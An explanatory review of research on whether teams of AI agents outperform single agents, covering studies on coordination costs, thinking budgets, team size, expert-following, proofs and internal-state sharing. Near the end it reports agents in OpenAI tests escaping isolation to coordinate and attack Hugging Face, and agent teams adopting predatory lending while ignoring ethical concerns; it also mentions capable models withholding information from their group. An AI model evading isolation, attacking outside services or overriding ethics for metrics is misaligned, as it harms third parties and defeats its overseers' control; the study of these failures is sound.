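The small differences in the table may be due to chance. For software bugs and command-line tasks, each configuration attempted only 20 problems, so each success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

It is also hard to tell how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues gave each system the same maximum number of total steps, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for each. A directed team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent 7.2, so the team would have had about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670. But they also report that directed teams had almost the same overall success rate as a single agent and less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. These results are consistent only if the successes-per-token figure counts tokens that the 4,800 average leaves out, such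 as those in messages. In that case, teams used more computation in total, which may explain part of their gain in financial analysis and would make their losses in planning look even worse.

### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues found that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of a benchmark's tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, and coordination still takes work. Below that threshold, teams don't always help. Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but directed teams did 81 percent better than single agents on financial analysis and 19 percent worse on command-line tasks.

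The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 percent of 16 further cases, each a combination of one model and one of the two software benchmarks. The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than this suggests, because results on the same benchmark are not independent. After allowing for this, Kim and colleagues treat the effect that represents the threshold as a pattern rather than a confirmed result. The related effect that remained clear is that, as expected, systems of all kinds do better on tasks where single agents do better.

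The study's first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations and had nearly the same extreme results, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 260 and describes the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle.

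Their formula for predicting success rates accounts for about 37 percent of the variation (*R*² = 0.373) among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so detailed measurements of coordination add little to the prediction. The full formula is better at choosing between arrangements. It picks the best of the five in 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice, but those configurations come from the same six benchmarks as the ones used to fit it.

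Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and directed teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since single agents already failed about half of the tasks. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

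A lead agent seemed to catch some mistakes. Single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for teams directed by a lead agent. A team can therefore lose information in its summaries and still use what it has more reliably than a single agent does. Letting the other agents message each other directly raised coordination failures from 1.8 percent in directed teams to 12.4 percent in mixed ones.

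### Equal thinking on multi-step questions

Tran and Kiela limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Their questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, the director's birthplace and the river that runs through it. They tested two models with openly available weights and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The table averages their results over two sets of questions. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.

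| Models | Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 100 | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| Open models | 500 | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini models | 100 | 32% | 45% | 46% |
| Gemini models | 500 | 45% | 46% | 47% |

Teams did better than the single agent on a budget of 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. They report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every larger budget.

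At 500 tokens, the single agent had a clear lead only with the open models. With Gemini, teams were level or slightly ahead, but Tran and Kiela found that Gemini doesn't reliably follow the token limit. A single agent tended to stop thinking well before the limit, while a team, which calls the model several times, produced more visible thought in total. The teams may therefore have used more computation in the Gemini tests. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer improved its accuracy in many of these tests, which fits this explanation.

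The other exception was heavily corrupted text, where teams outperformed single agents, as Tran and Kiela's theory predicted. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* adds that teams helped weaker models more, and that single agents sometimes interpreted the question too narrowly. The experiments did not include tools, so they are weak evidence about tasks where agents can gather different information.

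### Speed and team size

A team that is no more accurate than a single agent may still finish sooner. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks, assigning the tasks in advance so the agents did not have to negotiate. In one set, 18 of the tasks were independent. If 90 percent of the work can be done in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.8 with two agents and 3.6 with five. The measured speed-up averaged about 2.2 and was significantly below the limit overall, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it. When 16 of the 20 tasks depended on one another, extra agents saved almost no time.

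These conditions favour a team because the researchers had already divided the task. When agents had to choose their own tasks, they interfered with each other's changes, spent time on messages and waited for slow teammates.

Larger teams use a greater share of their tokens on coordination. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to the number of turns predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. With 4,800 tokens in total, each turn would get about 31, barely enough for a sentence or two. In their tests of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer-to-peer teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

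In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of around eight, which the paper calls the optimal size. But a customer pays for the total, which kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent working alone used 100,000 tokens and eight agents used 60,000 each, the average would fall by 40 percent, but the total would rise to 480,000. Tokens per agent also doesn't measure how good the application is or how quickly the team built it.

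Another study found the best results with 16 agents in a game where each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to name the country. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, the game ends when at least 85 percent of the agents agree for three rounds in a row, or when they run out of steps. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guess. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that teams that combined different models did better than teams that used only one model. The number 16 probably means little outside this game. Requiring 85 percent agreement also makes large groups look worse than they would if a single reader collected all the fragments and could see the whole flag.

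### Failing to follow the expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams can make good use of their most knowledgeable member, the expert. Four agents answered a question alone, discussed it for four rounds, and then gave their final answers. The majority's answer became the team's. On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 percent below their expert. Telling the team who the expert was did not close the gap.

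On these benchmarks, the researchers defined the expert as the model that did best on each question. This standard is demanding because a team could outscore every member overall and still fall short of it. Their other tests avoid this problem. In one, agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht, and the researchers gave a single agent the reasoning behind the coast guard's ranking. The team did much worse than that agent alone, even when everyone knew who had the information. These tests used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

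The transcripts suggest that agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. If the expert ranks an item first and three others rank it ninth, the average rank is seventh. With seven others, it is eighth. This may be why larger teams did worse. Compromise also meant that teams lost little accuracy when the researchers instructed one member to sabotage them.

The groups that talked in the ant maze also made little use of their best members. But Pappu and colleagues cite studies in which human teams did as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was, so working in a group doesn't fully explain the agents' failure.

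Some agents do not share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a test of eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that were cooperative but less competent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

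The agents had room to send the relevant information but either didn't send it or gave it too little weight, so a faster channel would not have solved these problems. Better training might solve them, since Pappu and colleagues suggest that models compromise partly because developers have trained them to be agreeable.

### Small teams with tools, and teams that write proofs

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* is more favourable to teams. It reports that, on questions that require tools such as web search, small models organised under a lead agent consistently did better than much larger single models, even when the larger models could use the tools directly.

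Whether this result favors scaling out depends on how much computation each system used, since a team of small models can use more than a single large model if it generates enough tokens. The finding is still useful to someone who can only run small models.

The study also found that the lead agent's ability mattered most, and that letting the other agents reason at length helped little or hurt. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in web research tests, where directed teams did better with strong workers under a weak leader than with weak workers under a strong one. The results may differ because the leaders in the two studies left different amounts for the other agents to work out.

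Computer-checked proofs should be a good case for teams, because a program can tell reliably whether each part is right. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program together with a proof that it does what its specification requires. The coordinated team works as follows:

1. One agent writes the program and states conditions that should hold while it runs.
2. A proof system turns these into separate statements to prove, and an automatic prover deals with the easy ones.
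3. Other agents work on the remaining statements in parallel.
4. If one of them concludes that its statement can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program.
5. The first agent revises the program, and the team keeps the proofs that still apply.

This avoids much of the usual loss in communication, because a formal statement contains everything that the agent needs to prove it. Even so, separate agents that each tried to solve the whole problem did better with three of the four main models:

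| Model | 16 separate agents, up to 32 turns each | Coordinated team, up to 128 agents with 8 turns each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The coordinated team had up to 1,024 turns in total, twice as many as the separate agents had. A problem counted as solved if any of the separate agents succeeded, which is fair here because the proof system can check whether a proof is correct.

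The team may have an advantage on longer problems. When Gloeckle and colleagues tried to verify sorting programs, the coordinated system kept improving its work over hundreds of calls to the model. It succeeded on Heapsort, a fairly complicated sorting method, but made only partial progress on a recursive version of Quicksort. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but the advantage is plausible because a team that keeps its finished proofs doesn't have to start again after each failure, as a new separate attempt would.

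### Parallel agents in practice

Companies have deployed teams of agents without waiting for matched comparisons. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times more tokens, which comes from Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system and compares a team with an ordinary chat. Anthropic reported that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, so its teams used roughly four times as many as a single agent.

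In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 did 90 percent better than a single Opus 4 agent. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained about 80 percent of the variation in performance on a web-browsing benchmark, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more computation. A team can still be a good choice if a single agent would fill its context window before using as many tokens.

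Developers have since begun to train models to work in teams. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, to decide when to divide a task and to direct up to 100 agents at once. The company reported that these teams finished some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used about 50 parallel workflows to port the software tool Bun. Large programs consist of many files, so agents can often port many parts at once.

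Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Most of the experiments described above used models from 2025 or earlier, which probably had little or no such training. Newer models may therefore share information and follow an expert more reliably than those models did.

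The announcement doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. One agent using the same model might have solved the problem with more time, or a hundred might have solved it almost as fast. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that parallel agents mainly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly as their number grows. He acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like. The mathematics result is some evidence that large teams can contribute to hard problems, but a comparison at several team sizes would be much more informative.

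Agents can also organise themselves on a large scale when nobody wants them to. During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and over 90 percent of the 533 active agents joined the attack once the group had found a method, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). This suggests that bad plans can spread as effectively as good ones when agents share information quickly.

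Infobae also describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, in which teams achieved better business results than a single agent on all 12 simulated tasks but behaved less ethically. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, while the team targeted customers in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 for business results and 0.35 for ethics.

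Some of the team's apparent advantage in this case came from doing something that the single agent refused to do. The researchers attribute the difference to the division of work, since agents with narrow jobs did not consider the whole problem and sometimes ignored ethical concerns raised by other agents. This is another case where agents received information in messages but did not use it. The difference was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two earlier models.

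### Sending internal states instead of text

If narrow channels limit teams, agents should do much better when they can exchange internal states. In 2025, Ramesh and Li tried this by pausing one model partway through its calculation, mixing in another model's internal state, and letting the first one finish. On coordination games and reasoning questions, they reported results up to 27 percent better than with text messages, using less than a quarter of the compute.

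In the same year, Fu and colleagues passed more information between models. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has read. Fu's team trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model could use. Their method was about 3 to 5 percent more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast.

Copies of the same model can share internal states without a translator. In LatentMAS, also from 2025, each agent reasons in internal states without writing them out, then passes its cache to the next agent. Zou and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 14.6 percent on nine benchmarks and answers about four times as fast.

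These accuracy gains are modest for such a large increase in bandwidth. In the earlier example, an internal state had about 7,500 times as many bits as a token. If most of those bits had been useful and text had been the main obstacle, accuracy might have improved much more. The time savings are more impressive, and at a fixed budget they would leave more computation for the task.

Many of the test questions were short, however, and every agent could often read the whole question, so the agents had little information that others lacked. A more direct test would give each agent in a team a different long document. It would compare a team that exchanges text, a team that exchanges internal states, and a single agent that reads all the documents, with the same total compute for each. If exchanging internal states brought the team close to the single agent's performance, information lost when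 agents exchange text would probably be the main reason ordinary teams fall behind.

Such a result would be hard to count as a success for scaling out, because these teams are partway to being a single system. An agent that inherits another's entire cache is hard to distinguish from a single agent continuing its own work.
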